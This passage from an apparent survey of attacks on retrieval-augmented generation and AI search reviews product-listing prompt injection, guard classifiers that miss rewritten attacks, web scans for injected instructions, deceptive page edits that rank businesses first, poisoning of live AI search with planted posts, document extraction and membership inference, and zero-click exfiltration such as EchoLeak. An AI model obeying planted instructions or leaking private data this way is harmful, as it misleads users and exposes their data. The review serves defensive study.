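136/200 (retrieved) × 51/136 (passed on by the reranker) × 35/51 (recommended) = 35/200 = 17.5%

In the frozen-context test, 147 of the 200 reached the generator and 92 were recommended. An operator who relied on that test would overestimate the attack's success by a factor of 2.6.

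The first loss occurs because the appended instruction is unrelated to the customer's query, so it moves the listing's vector away from the query's. The loss is larger with BM25, which scores longer documents lower. Only 50.5% of the attacked listings were retrieved.

Yin and colleagues attribute the attack's collapse mainly to retrieval, but their figures suggest retrieval was only part of the cause. If retrieval had removed 32% of the listings and nothing else had changed, about 63 of the 92 successes would have remained. The reranker also passed on only 37.5% of the listings it received in the end-to-end test (51 of 136), compared with 73.5% in the frozen-context test (147 of 200). Position may explain some of this gap. The frozen-context test always put the attacked listing tenth, where the reranker was easiest to hijack, while in the end-to-end test it could appear anywhere among the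 ten.

The result applies to one fixed text. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG copies the question into its documents so that the system retrieves them. An attacker could presumably also copy the question into a text containing an injected instruction, but Yin and colleagues did not test this.

### Why rewriting works better

CORE-reason succeeded for 48% of products with BM25 and 59% with the dense retriever, slightly more than in the frozen-context test. Its text tends to repeat the customer's query, which makes the retriever rank it higher. The dense retriever returned 98.5% of the CORE-reason listings. PoisonedRAG has the same retrieval condition, but here the attacker edits an existing product page instead of planting a new document.

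The CORE attacks also worked across all four relevance labels, raising products that raters had judged irrelevant to the search as well as more relevant ones. TAP was noticeably weaker on irrelevant products. Most of TAP's listings passed retrieval (87–89.5%), but the reranker often placed them outside the top five.

The gradient-based attacks had final success rates of at most 2.5% with both retrievers. Yin and colleagues present this as a collapse in the pipeline, and it is one compared with the published success rates. Failure to be retrieved cannot be the main reason for the difference from earlier studies, because these attacks also scored at most 2.5% in the frozen-context test. The choice of model, products or settings may matter more. For STS, the researchers also halved the published search budget to save computing time, though in a sample of 50 queries the search had mostly stopped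 improving by that point.

Frozen-context tests can also understate an attack's success. Yin and colleagues repeated their tests with the product originally ranked sixth, the highest-ranked product that does not reach the generator. With the dense retriever, CORE-reason succeeded in 75.5% of end-to-end trials, compared with 55% in the frozen-context test. The average success rate across all seven attacks with that retriever was also slightly higher end to end (34.1% compared with 31.4%). A seller whose product almost reaches the generator has the most to gain from such a rewrite, and a frozen-context test would understate that gain.

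### A guard that recognises known attacks

A guard is a classifier that checks text and flags what looks hostile. Yin and colleagues tried three existing ones, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and scored them by F1. This measure combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Prompt Guard scored 95.6% on the instruction-override attack and 80.6% on STS, both of which carry obvious signs of tampering. It scored only 0.5% on CORE-review and zero on CORE-reason and TAP. The other two guards scored at most 11.3% on the CORE attacks. The two CORE attacks worked best end to end, yet all three guards rarely detected them, probably because the attacks read like ordinary sales copy.

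The researchers then retrained Prompt Guard on attacked and clean listings from 104 queries and tested it on queries it had not seen. When half of the test listings contained an attack, the average F1 was about 97%. When only about one in ten did, which is closer to the share in a working pipeline, F1 fell to about 81%, and about 29% of the listings it flagged were clean. At those average rates, in a batch of 1,000 listings with 100 attacks, the model would catch roughly 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag roughly 39 clean listings.

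Yin and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the larger number of clean listings, which accounts for most of them. Judging by the balanced test, the guard flagged just under 3% of clean listings. With nine clean listings per attack, this rate would make about a fifth of the alarms false. That share grows as attacks become rarer. If attackers had altered one document in 1,000, the same rate would produce about 28 false alarms for every real attack.

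The training data also contained examples of all seven attacks, so the 97% measures how well the guard recognises familiar methods in new listings. None of the attackers tried to evade the guard. David C warns against relying on filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A guard trained on examples can generalise further than a list of phrases, but measuring how far would require a test with an attacker who adapts to it.

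### Limits of the product-search tests

Some choices in this experiment make the attacks look stronger than they might be elsewhere. Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because their earlier tests had found it vulnerable as a reranker, and they used it in both roles, so one weakness can affect both stages. The system also judged products only by their titles and bullet points, while a real shop has ratings and sales figures, which a seller can't change by editing a listing.

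Other choices may make the attacks look weaker. The CORE attacks used Qwen3-8B to write their texts, and a more capable model might write better ones. The attacker edited only one listing per query and did not try to adapt to the guard. All the tests concern product search, so the percentages may not apply to questions about health, politics or internet providers. The experiment leaves out query rewriting, which would make it harder for an attacker to match the exact words of a search.

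### How often injected instructions appear on the web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages each month. Google first searched for typical phrases, then used Gemini to judge the purpose of the surrounding text, and then had people check the results. Gemini's step was necessary because most of the phrase matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

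Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI systems away, and a small number of instructions aimed at stealing data or deleting files. Most were unsophisticated, and many of the harmful ones looked like experiments by individual site owners. Detections in the malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the post doesn't include the number of detections. The archive also leaves out most social media.

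In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 known phrases and checked the matches partly by hand. This left 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts, and site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions themselves. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Only 1,521 of these were meant to manipulate reputations, for example by promoting a product or demanding a citation. Far more were meant to make the model output nonsense or to stop it from reusing the page's content. About 87% of the instructions were invisible to human visitors.

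Finding an instruction in a page does not show whether a model followed it. Khodayari and colleagues therefore took 100 of the instructions they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They supplied each page in four formats, which gave 5,200 runs. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML code and 0.2% with the raw server response. Small models given plain text had the highest rate, at 8%. Closed models such as GPT followed the instruction in 5 of 800 runs across all formats.

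Resistance explains only part of these low rates. About a quarter of the raw-response runs ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model. Converting a page to plain text also removes instructions placed in the server's headers, so the model may never have received the instruction in some of the plain-text runs. However, the test gave every page directly to the model. A search engine would have to retrieve the page first, which would lower the success rate further.

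Both scans looked for explicit commands, since those contain phrases a program can search for. In the product-search tests, a fixed command of this kind succeeded in only 12–17.5% of end-to-end trials with the tenth-ranked product. The CORE rewrites succeeded in 46.5–59%, but they read like reviews and buying guides, so neither scan would likely have counted them.

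## Manipulating the answers of public AI search

Search engine optimisation (SEO) means changing web pages so that a search engine ranks them higher. A higher rank is worth money because people may never look at options further down. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) cites field evidence of this effect from the travel site Expedia. Someone given ten links can still see who published each page and open several. A generative search engine combines the pages into one answer, where a hotel's claim about itself may look like the search engine's own judgement.

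Publishers also compete for fewer places, since the model cites only a few of the pages it consults. To influence the answer, a publisher must meet the same retrieval and generation conditions as an attacker who plants a document.

### Rewriting pages for the language model

In 2024 Aggarwal and colleagues introduced generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means changing web content so that AI search cites or recommends it. They proposed stylistic changes such as a more authoritative tone, added statistics and references, smoother prose and rarer words. Their test set had about 1,000 questions with five web pages each. They measured a page's visibility by the number of words devoted to it in the answer, and they changed only one page at a time.

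Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested these methods more widely, with about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Their queries covered shopping, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. For each rewritten document, they compared its place in the order of citations before and after the change:

gain = rank before − rank after

Most of the methods had little or no effect in most of the six areas. Moving a document earlier in the model's input, which is roughly what successful SEO does, helped far more. This fits the position effect that Chen and Koudas found for ChatGPT's model but not for Gemini's.

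The gains also shrank as more publishers adopted a method, partly because sources compete for a fixed set of ranks. If an answer cites all five of its sources, one can move up only if another moves down, so the average gain in rank must be zero when all five adopt the method. A publisher may still feel obliged to adopt it to avoid losing places to those that do.

In the product-search tests of Yin and colleagues, rewritten listings often reached the final recommendations, but those listings were tailored to a known query. The methods in C-SEO Bench apply one general change of style without knowing the user's query, which may explain their weaker results.

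### Where persuasion becomes deception

Puerto and colleagues divide the field into white-hat methods, which improve a page's content, and black-hat methods, which attack the model, for example with hidden instructions. They count all of Aggarwal's methods as white-hat. But one of these methods, adding statistics, is honest only if the statistics are real, and a language model that rewrites the page can easily make some up.

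In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated a publisher repeatedly rewriting its pages with an automatic generative engine optimization (GEO) tool. Over five rounds on shopping queries, the tool adapted the pages to a platform that warned its model about manipulation. The first edits were mild, but unsupported claims and invented details accumulated, and the pages ended up worse than the originals. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search.

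SIREN measures how well outright deception works once the model has the page. Caville and colleagues, at the University of Queensland and Curtin University, asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 four questions about local businesses, such as the top five restaurants in a large city, and saved the pages each model's search returned. In seven of the eight combinations of question and model, they chose a real business missing from the answer, and in the eighth they chose the one ranked last of three. They then edited one saved page that mentioned the business and gave the model all the pages again in the same order.

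Each trial used one of 23 techniques. The techniques differ in where the added text goes (the visible page, a link or image description, or the page's metadata), whether it is encoded, and whether it is a claim or an instruction. A language model proposed an edit, received the resulting ranking and tried again, up to 20 times.

The chosen business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials. As a control, the researchers ran each of the eight unedited sets 20 times, and the business never came first in those 160 answers. Chance variation therefore can't explain the result, even with 20 attempts per trial.

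The 50% figure combines two stages of testing. In the first, all 23 techniques were tried on two questions and succeeded in 40 of 92 trials. The researchers then tested the eight most successful techniques on two new questions, and these succeeded in 22 of 32 trials. Only 12 of the 124 trials succeeded on the first attempt. On the live web, an attacker would have to wait for the search engine to pick up each new version of the page, so 20 attempts could take a long time.

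A successful edit didn't always keep working. Caville and colleagues tried each of the 62 winning edits in ten fresh sessions, and the business came first in 93.6% of Haiku's answers and 58.3% of Sonnet's. Multiplying these figures by the success rates in the trials gives the chance that a technique finds a winning edit and that the edit then works for the next person who asks:

Haiku: 39/62 × 0.936 = 59%

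Sonnet: 23/62 × 0.583 = 22%

Claims worked much better than instructions. With all 23 techniques in use, ranking claims and made-up lists in the visible text succeeded in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions in the same place succeeded in 2 of 12. Sonnet sometimes identified the instructions as planted and named the page they came from. It was less consistent at spotting false claims, which look like ordinary web content.

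One trial edited the link and image descriptions on a wildlife tour operator's own site. When the edits added general praise, Sonnet gave the operator an honourable mention. The operator rose to second place when the edits copied the format of its rivals' review scores, claiming a top ranking and 4.9 out of 5 from 1,057 reviews, though Sonnet still wrote that it "markets itself as" top-rated. It dropped off the list when the same badge was repeated across many links. With the repetition removed, it came first, and Sonnet presented the invented figures as fact.

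SIREN tests models on a frozen context, and both models are from Anthropic. Caville and colleagues didn't test truthful edits, so it is unclear how much of the effect depends on lying. In six of the eight combinations, the edited page was a blog or guide, so a business would first have to control the page or persuade its owner to change it.

### Ordinary posts on the live web

Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University tested whether new content gets into real answers in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026). In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten AI search tools and recorded the sites the tools cited. For each tool, at least six of the ten most-cited sites accept posts from ordinary users. The researchers also tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and on 15 of them neither step was especially hard.

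In April they published articles on nine sites that the tools often cited. The articles covered three topics:

- an invented concept, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol";
- an invented product, a split ergonomic keyboard;
- an opinion question, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years.

They drafted the articles with ChatGPT, edited them by hand and planted made-up names and figures that they could recognise later. For a week they asked every tool five questions a day about each topic. Of the 1,004 answers they collected, 176 (17.5%) cited one of the articles and 75 (7.5%) contained a planted detail.

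The invented concept was cited most widely, by eight of the ten tools. Liu and colleagues report rates from the first day a tool cited an article. The last column below instead shows the number of citing answers divided by the 35 questions planned for each tool over the week.

| Tool | Answers from first citation on | Cited an article | Contained a planted detail | Cited, as share of 35 planned questions |
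|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% | 86% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% | 86% |
| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% | 46% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% | 43% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% | 37% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% | 37% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% | 20% |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% | 14% |
| DeepSeek | – | – | – | 0% |
| Qwen | – | – | – | 0% |

The published rate measures how a tool behaves once it has found the articles, while the last column is closer to what an attacker would get in the first week. Yuanbao's 100% comes from five answers on the final day. Search Engine Journal points out that the researchers don't specify which Google product they mean by "Google AI".

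A tool can cite an article without using its claims. Perplexity cited the articles 13 times without repeating a planted detail, whereas Doubao repeated one in about two-thirds of its answers. The count of repeated details shows whether a planted name or figure appeared in an answer, but not whether the tool endorsed it or whether a reader would accept it.

### Topics that failed, and a repeat with ten more

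The systems cited articles on the other two topics much less often. Only Perplexity, Qwen and Wenxin cited the opinion articles, in 16 answers, and three answers repeated a planted detail. Only Doubao, Qwen and Wenxin cited the keyboard articles, in 31 answers, and four answers repeated a planted detail. With about 350 planned questions per topic, the citation rates were roughly 5% and 9%, compared with 37% for the invented concept.

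Competition from existing pages is a likely reason for the opinion result, since many people have written about AI and programmers. The keyboard result is harder to explain, because the keyboard was as fictional as the protocol. Perhaps a tool asked whether to buy a keyboard can discuss many real products, while a tool asked about a non-existent protocol has only the planted articles to use. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, because the subject, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

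The researchers then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a television show and a theme park. They published one post about each topic on each of three sites and asked every tool three questions a day for a week. Nine of the ten topics appeared in at least one tool's answers. The exception was an aroma storage box, whose name the tools apparently misread or rewrote. Of the 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a post and 604 (28.8%) contained a planted detail, though DeepSeek again cited nothing.

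The repeat makes it less likely that the Cactus Gravity Protocol was a lucky choice. However, all ten topics were invented, and the three sites were the ones that had worked best the first time. The repeat therefore confirms that posts can fill a gap in what the web covers, but it doesn't test whether they can displace established sources.

### Placement against volume

Liu and colleagues wrote pairs of matching articles about five little-known travel destinations. They put one article from each pair on a site that AI search tools often cited and the other on a site that the tools rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first citation or planted detail in all five cases. The researchers then added more posts to the rarely or never cited sites. The best of these sites needed 20 posts before a citation or planted detail appeared, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site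 received no citation within a week.

Publishing more articles on a good site increased citations, with diminishing returns. The team published between one and 20 articles on Sohu, a Chinese media platform, using a different invented topic for each amount. One article brought 24 citations across the ten tools, five brought 65, and 20 brought 128, or about six per article. Some of the difference may come from the topics themselves, since each amount had its own. ChatGPT cited none of these articles.

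The researchers deleted the original articles after 11 days, but Doubao still cited the invented concept on each of the next four days.

### How hard it is to publish what the engines cite

Mochizuki and colleagues study the same problem without publishing any web content themselves. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with a company, QueryLift. The paper defines a *content-injection barrier* as the practical difficulty of getting material onto a given kind of site. Social platforms and self-owned sites have a low barrier, news media and companies a medium one, and universities and governments a high one. Sites run by the party in question count as primary sources, and rival parties' sites have their own category.

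The 3,861 answers come from 33 questions about each of 13 parties, put to three engines with three user profiles. GPT-5 almost never cited low-barrier sites and relied heavily on the parties' own sites. These supplied 67% of its citations in the United States and 83% in Japan. For Claude Sonnet 4, the shares were 17% and 54%, and most of its other citations went to medium-barrier sites. Telling the engine that the user was a well-informed progressive, a well-informed conservative or a neutral novice made almost no difference.

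The sources cited depended more on which party the question was about. For questions about the Republican Party, which was in power in the United States, the party's own sites supplied 10% of GPT-5's citations and about 1% of Claude's and Gemini's. For the other American parties, their own sites supplied 87% of GPT-5's citations, 21% of Claude's and 20% of Gemini's. Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that ruling parties are more exposed to manipulation.

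That conclusion needs some caution. The American comparison sets one ruling party against the Democrats and three small parties, and small parties get less press coverage, so their own sites face less competition. The gap was also much smaller in Japan. In Claude's and Gemini's answers, most of the sources that replaced the Republican Party's own pages were medium-barrier sites, where an outsider would usually need an editor's approval to publish.

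These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks, and an engine that rarely cites low-barrier sites is not necessarily safe. GPT-5 rarely cited such sites when official party pages were available, but ChatGPT cited the Fudan posts when there were no other sources on the subject. The two studies used different questions and different versions of the product, but together they suggest that an engine's choice of sources depends considerably on what else is available.

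### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

A government that wants to influence AI answers can publish far more content than a hotel owner can. Mochizuki and colleagues cite Doppelganger, an operation described by the research group EU DisinfoLab. It spread Russian propaganda through more than 700 websites that imitated real news outlets. Content from such sites could enter an AI answer through a live search, or through the model's training data if a developer collects it.

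The number of sites indicates how much propaganda is available, but not how often chatbots repeat it. The Fudan experiments excluded political content, so they offer only indirect evidence, and that evidence is mixed. Eight of ten tools cited a claim that nobody else had written about, and a propagandist can invent such claims. But posts on a widely debated question appeared in only about one answer in 20, and 40 posts on a self-hosted site had no effect within a week. A network of imitation news sites is more like that self-hosted site than like a popular platform.

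On this evidence, propaganda is more likely to appear in a chatbot's answer about an obscure or newly invented story than in one about a war or election that thousands of outlets cover. That could still do harm, since people often ask a chatbot about a rumour because they can't find reliable coverage of it.

### Why publishers compete, and a proposal to change the rewards

Xu, Guo and Xiong assume that citations now decide which publishers get traffic and reputation. Companies already sell services to help publishers win citations. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers of GEO or similar services, with advertised entry prices for English-language customers ranging from $29 to $2,500 a month. They also paid one Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao had cited one and repeated its planted details.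 The test shows that an attempt can be cheap, but one purchase isn't enough to estimate how often such services work.

General improvements in style did little in C-SEO Bench, while false claims often worked in SIREN. If these results hold in live search, publishers who are willing to lie have an advantage over those who only write well, which may put honest publishers under pressure.

A platform could simply punish pages that look manipulated. Xu, Guo and Xiong argue that this runs into a problem, which they set out in a simplified model. The platform's best penalty strength is

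α* = max{0, (*B* − μβρσ*q*σ*m*) / (*Q* + γ)}

*B* is how quickly the penalty reduces the visibility of manipulated pages, and ρ is the correlation between a page's quality and its signs of manipulation. The other symbols are the cost of penalising good pages (μ), the weight the engine gives to quality (β), how much pages vary in quality and in manipulation (σ*q* and σ*m*), and terms that limit how strong the penalty should be (*Q* and γ). If good pages also tend to use GEO techniques, ρ is high and the penalty also applies to useful content. For example, if *B* is 0.4 and μβσ*q*σ*m* is 0.5, the best penalty is zero once ρ reaches 0.8.

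The proposed VCR ("verifiable-content rewards") method rewards edits that make supported facts more prominent. The platform compares a page's old and new versions and gives the page a suspicion score, which rises with the size of the edit and its resemblance to known GEO tricks. It then lowers the score for each fact that the edit makes more prominent, provided the old version supports that fact. For example, a page about earbuds earns credit for bringing forward the battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but not for adding "industry-leading". The platform places pages with lower scores earlier in the model's input and warns the model about manipulation, but removes nothing.

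Xu, Guo and Xiong tested VCR in simulations with three sets of queries and three answer engines. They call a page's visibility *g*₀ before any rewriting, *g*ₐ after rewriting with no defence, and *g*_d after rewriting with the defence on. Their main score adds the share of visibility that the defence removes to the publisher's change from its original level:

Net = (*g*ₐ − *g*_d)/*g*ₐ + (*g*_d − *g*₀)/*g*₀ = *g*_d/*g*₀ − *g*_d/*g*ₐ

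VCR had the highest Net score in all nine combinations, by an average of 12.1 percentage points over the best alternative. But a high Net score is weak evidence that a defence works, because a system with no defence can score higher. Without a defence, *g*_d equals *g*ₐ, and Net becomes *g*ₐ/*g*₀ − 1. On shopping queries with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, VCR scored 16.6 points, while the published figures imply that the same rewritten pages would have scored about 19 with no defence.

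The two parts of the score are more informative. VCR removed between 5% and 29% of the rewritten pages' visibility and kept publishers' visibility within five percentage points of its level before any rewriting. Rejecting suspicious pages outright removed about half of their visibility in the shopping test with Gemini, but left publishers with about half of their original visibility. A language model rated VCR's pages slightly higher than those of the next-best defence (0.760 against 0.741) and rated the two defences' answers almost equally (0.520 for VCR against 0.515).

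Under VCR, a publisher could gain visibility by making real details more prominent, and would have less to gain from empty praise. But the platform checks a new version of a page only against the old one, so a page that was false from the start could be rewarded for making its false claims more prominent. Xu, Guo and Xiong chose this check because accepting outside pages as evidence worked worse in their tests. An attacker could then create a page to support its own false claims.

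The method also depends on having an earlier version of the page. A new page receives no credit, and because the platform has detected no edit, the published procedure assigns it no suspicion either. The Fudan posts were all new pages, so VCR would have done nothing about them beyond giving the model its general warning.

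## Data leaks and misdirected search agents

An attacker may want to learn what a private collection contains, rather than change the system's answers with planted documents or injected instructions. Of the 64 attack papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, 16 are mainly about such leaks. The attacker often needs only to ask questions and read the answers, as an ordinary user can.

### Getting a system to repeat its documents

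In a data extraction attack, one part of the query steers the retriever towards some region of the private collection, and another part asks the generator to reproduce the retrieved text. The attacker then sends more queries aimed at other regions.

Reported success rates can be very high. Chen, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems via Knowledge Asymmetry Exploitation*, report an extraction rate above 91% for collections on one subject and 83% for collections on several. But researchers have tested their attacks with different data, models and measures, so such figures are hard to compare. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, therefore ran six attacks under the same conditions. Their four collections held medical questions and answers,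 emails from the company Enron, Harry Potter text and encyclopedia entries about Pokémon. They scored the retrieval step of each attack as

different target documents retrieved / all items retrieved, counting repeats

The strongest attack, DGEA, scored 60.9% on average. If 100 queries retrieve five documents each, about 305 of those 500 results are different documents. They could be a third of a small collection or a tiny part of a large one, so the score measures how efficiently the attacker explores the collection, not how much of it leaks. The attacker also can't read a retrieved document unless the generator reproduces it.

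DGEA searches for strings of tokens whose vectors lie far from anything already extracted. These strings are not natural language, so even the documents they retrieve match them weakly. When Qi and colleagues made the retriever discard documents below a minimum similarity, DGEA's score fell to 24.0%. DGEA was also much less effective when the attacker tuned the strings on a different embedding model from the retriever's.

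Another attack, IKEA, uses ordinary-looking questions about the subjects in the collection. Its score rose from 24.5% to 31.3% under the similarity threshold, but discarding weak matches also reduces the total number of items retrieved, so the score can rise even when fewer documents leak. A filter that rejected suspicious queries stopped most of the other attacks but had little effect on IKEA, because its questions never include requests to copy text. As a result, the attacker receives paraphrases instead of exact text. This would protect a publisher's wording fairly well, but a paraphrase can still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

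### Finding out whether a document is in the index

In membership inference, the attacker already has a document and wants to know whether the system's collection contains it. The answer alone can be sensitive. If a clinic's index covers only patients with a certain disease, finding someone's record there reveals that the person has the disease. The technique also has legitimate uses, such as checking whether a company has indexed a copyrighted article without permission.

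Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, do this with 30 natural-sounding yes-or-no questions per document. A language model writes questions that are hard to answer without the document, and a second model answers them with the document in front of it. The attacker then puts the questions to the target system and computes a membership score:

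*S* = (number of correct answers − λ × number of "I don't know" answers) / 30

The constant λ sets the penalty for an "I don't know" response, which is often a stronger sign than a wrong answer that the document is missing. The attacker chooses the minimum score for counting a document as present by testing the method on similar documents known to be absent.

The researchers tested 1,000 documents that were in the index and 1,000 that were not, for each of three public collections of medical and scientific papers. The target system rewrote every question before searching and passed three documents to the generator. Across four generators, a randomly chosen indexed document scored higher than a randomly chosen unindexed one 93–99.5% of the time. Testing each document cost less than two cents.

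The attack performs less well when false alarms must be rare. With the cut-off set so that 1% of absent documents were wrongly flagged, it found between 26% and 91% of the documents that were present. With one generator on the COVID-19 collection, it found 52%. If an attacker tested 1,000 documents at that rate and 50 were in the index, the attack would flag about 26 correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so about a quarter of the flags would be false.

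Older membership attacks use odd or openly probing queries. A GPT-4o classifier given a few examples flagged 63–100% of those queries but only 1.2% of Naseh and colleagues' queries, and a commercial detector flagged 5% of theirs. Their attack fails mostly when the generator can answer the questions without any document, because its answers are then similar whether or not the document is present. Public research papers are prone to this problem. A model is less likely to know the contents of private records, so the attack might work better on them, but the experiments didn't include any.

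### How a planted message can carry data out

The attacks above require access to the system, but an outsider without it can sometimes get an employee's assistant to send out private data. The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes it as the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything.

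*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) outlines the chain. The attacker sends an email, Copilot later retrieves it as context, and the model follows an instruction in it. Copilot then collects other private content and includes it in a request that the attacker can observe. The attack needs three conditions together:

- **Untrusted text comes in.** If outsiders could not place text where the assistant reads it, the attacker would have no way to deliver the instruction.
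- **Private text is in reach.** An assistant that can read only public pages has no secrets to send.
- **There is a way out.** Without one, the private text might appear in the employee's own answer, but it would not reach the attacker.

Removing any one of these conditions stops this kind of theft, even if the model still follows the injected instruction. But each condition is also a feature customers want. For example, an email assistant would be of little use if it didn't read mail from outsiders.

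Microsoft fixed the flaw in the service it hosts and reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to both ratings, an attacker could use the flaw over a network without an account or any action by the victim.

Earlier cases show that data can leak by different routes. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which the assistant put inbox data into a link that the victim had to click. Amazon dealt with a leak in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links, which blocked that route but did not make the model any better at recognising hostile text.

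Closing that route would not have prevented ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could read a user's Gmail and browse the web. In the attack, an email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. As with EchoLeak, the evidence comes from a demonstration, not from known victims. Any agent that can open web pages can pick up hostile instructions from them and may also leak private text through the addresses it visits.

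### More pages, more exposure

Search agents read more pages than a system that searches once, so they have more chances to meet a hostile one. If each page has a chance *p* of being hostile, it is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* pages are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting at least one hostile page is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The result depends heavily on *p*. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about eight web pages per million. In *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) classed 380 of 8,933 top search results (4.3%) as content farms or similarly low-credibility sites. Most such sites are probably not hostile, so 4.3% is a high value for *p*. The table uses both figures and one in between. Its middle column uses the average number of pages that ChatGPT's model consulted per question in the tests by Chen and Koudas.

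| Chance that a page is hostile | 5 pages | 26 pages | 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in a million | 0.004% | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 4.3% | 19.7% | 68.1% | 98.8% |

The formula assumes that every page has the same chance of being hostile and that the chances are independent. Real searches break this assumption because related queries often return the same pages. If an agent's 100 results include only 30 different pages, the last figure in the table falls from 98.8% to about 73%. The formula also leaves out the risk that an attacker who knows which pages recur often can target one of them and affect many questions at once.

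### Thirteen words on a popular page

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested this approach at Cornell Tech and reported the results in a May 2026 preprint, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software, to three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites where users post content, mainly Reddit, supplied 17–23% of the pages retrieved. Some pages came up repeatedly, including a YouTube video that OmniThink retrieved for 11 different questions comparing products.

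For each agent and topic, the researchers chose the user-content page that the agent had retrieved most often. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending something fictional, such as a restaurant that doesn't exist, without publishing anything on the live web. They put the words in the short snippet that accompanies a search result, which is often all these agents see of a Reddit page because Reddit blocks simple downloads.

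| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered page returned | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report mentioned the fictional item | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Mentioned it, when the page was returned | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The abstract's figure of 38–51% for reports that cited the text comes from the last row of the results table, which covers only runs where the search returned the altered page. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports mentioned the fictional item, which is still a high rate for one sentence on one page. The search returned the page in more than half of each agent's runs, a pattern that independent chances would not produce.

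The attack's success varied widely by topic. When the agents retrieved the page, 45–100% of reports mentioned a fictional alternative to a roadside assistance company, but at most 30% mentioned a fictional cryptocurrency. For two supplement topics, the agents rarely or never retrieved a suitable page, so the attack had almost no chance of working.

Some of the advantage remained in another test, where the agents received full Reddit threads instead of short snippets. About 130 words were added at the end of up to three threads. The addition made up at most 4% of the text retrieved, yet 18–31% of all reports mentioned the fictional item.

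Some choices in the experiment favoured the attacker. The researchers picked the target pages from the agents' own search logs, whereas a real attacker would have to guess from ordinary searches. The model that wrote the planted text was also given 80% of the questions on each topic. All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model. A real post would also have to get past moderation and wait for the search engine to index it. According to Antipov's *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* (2026), a Russian-language news report, Reddit responded that it has long fought spam, bots and coordinated campaigns.

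Moderators of some supplement forums told Zhang and colleagues that they were already seeing such posts. The researchers then simulated the attack on 460 questions about poorly tested supplements. Co-STORM mentioned a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

Attacking commercial agents would have required posting false content publicly, so the researchers could only count the agents' citations. User-content sites supplied 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations, but only three of the 748 from OpenAI's agent. The attack surface therefore seems to differ greatly between products, although an agent can also use pages it doesn't cite.

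### One unreliable page among real results

The Cornell Tech attack could work only if a search returned the altered page. Dong and colleagues remove that condition by adding an unreliable page to real search results themselves, and they test many more models. Their SafeSearch benchmark has 300 ordinary questions, with one unreliable page added for each. The page may contain misinformation, an advertisement, biased claims, harmful advice or an injected instruction. A language model then judges whether the answer shows the intended harm, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers more than 95% of the time.

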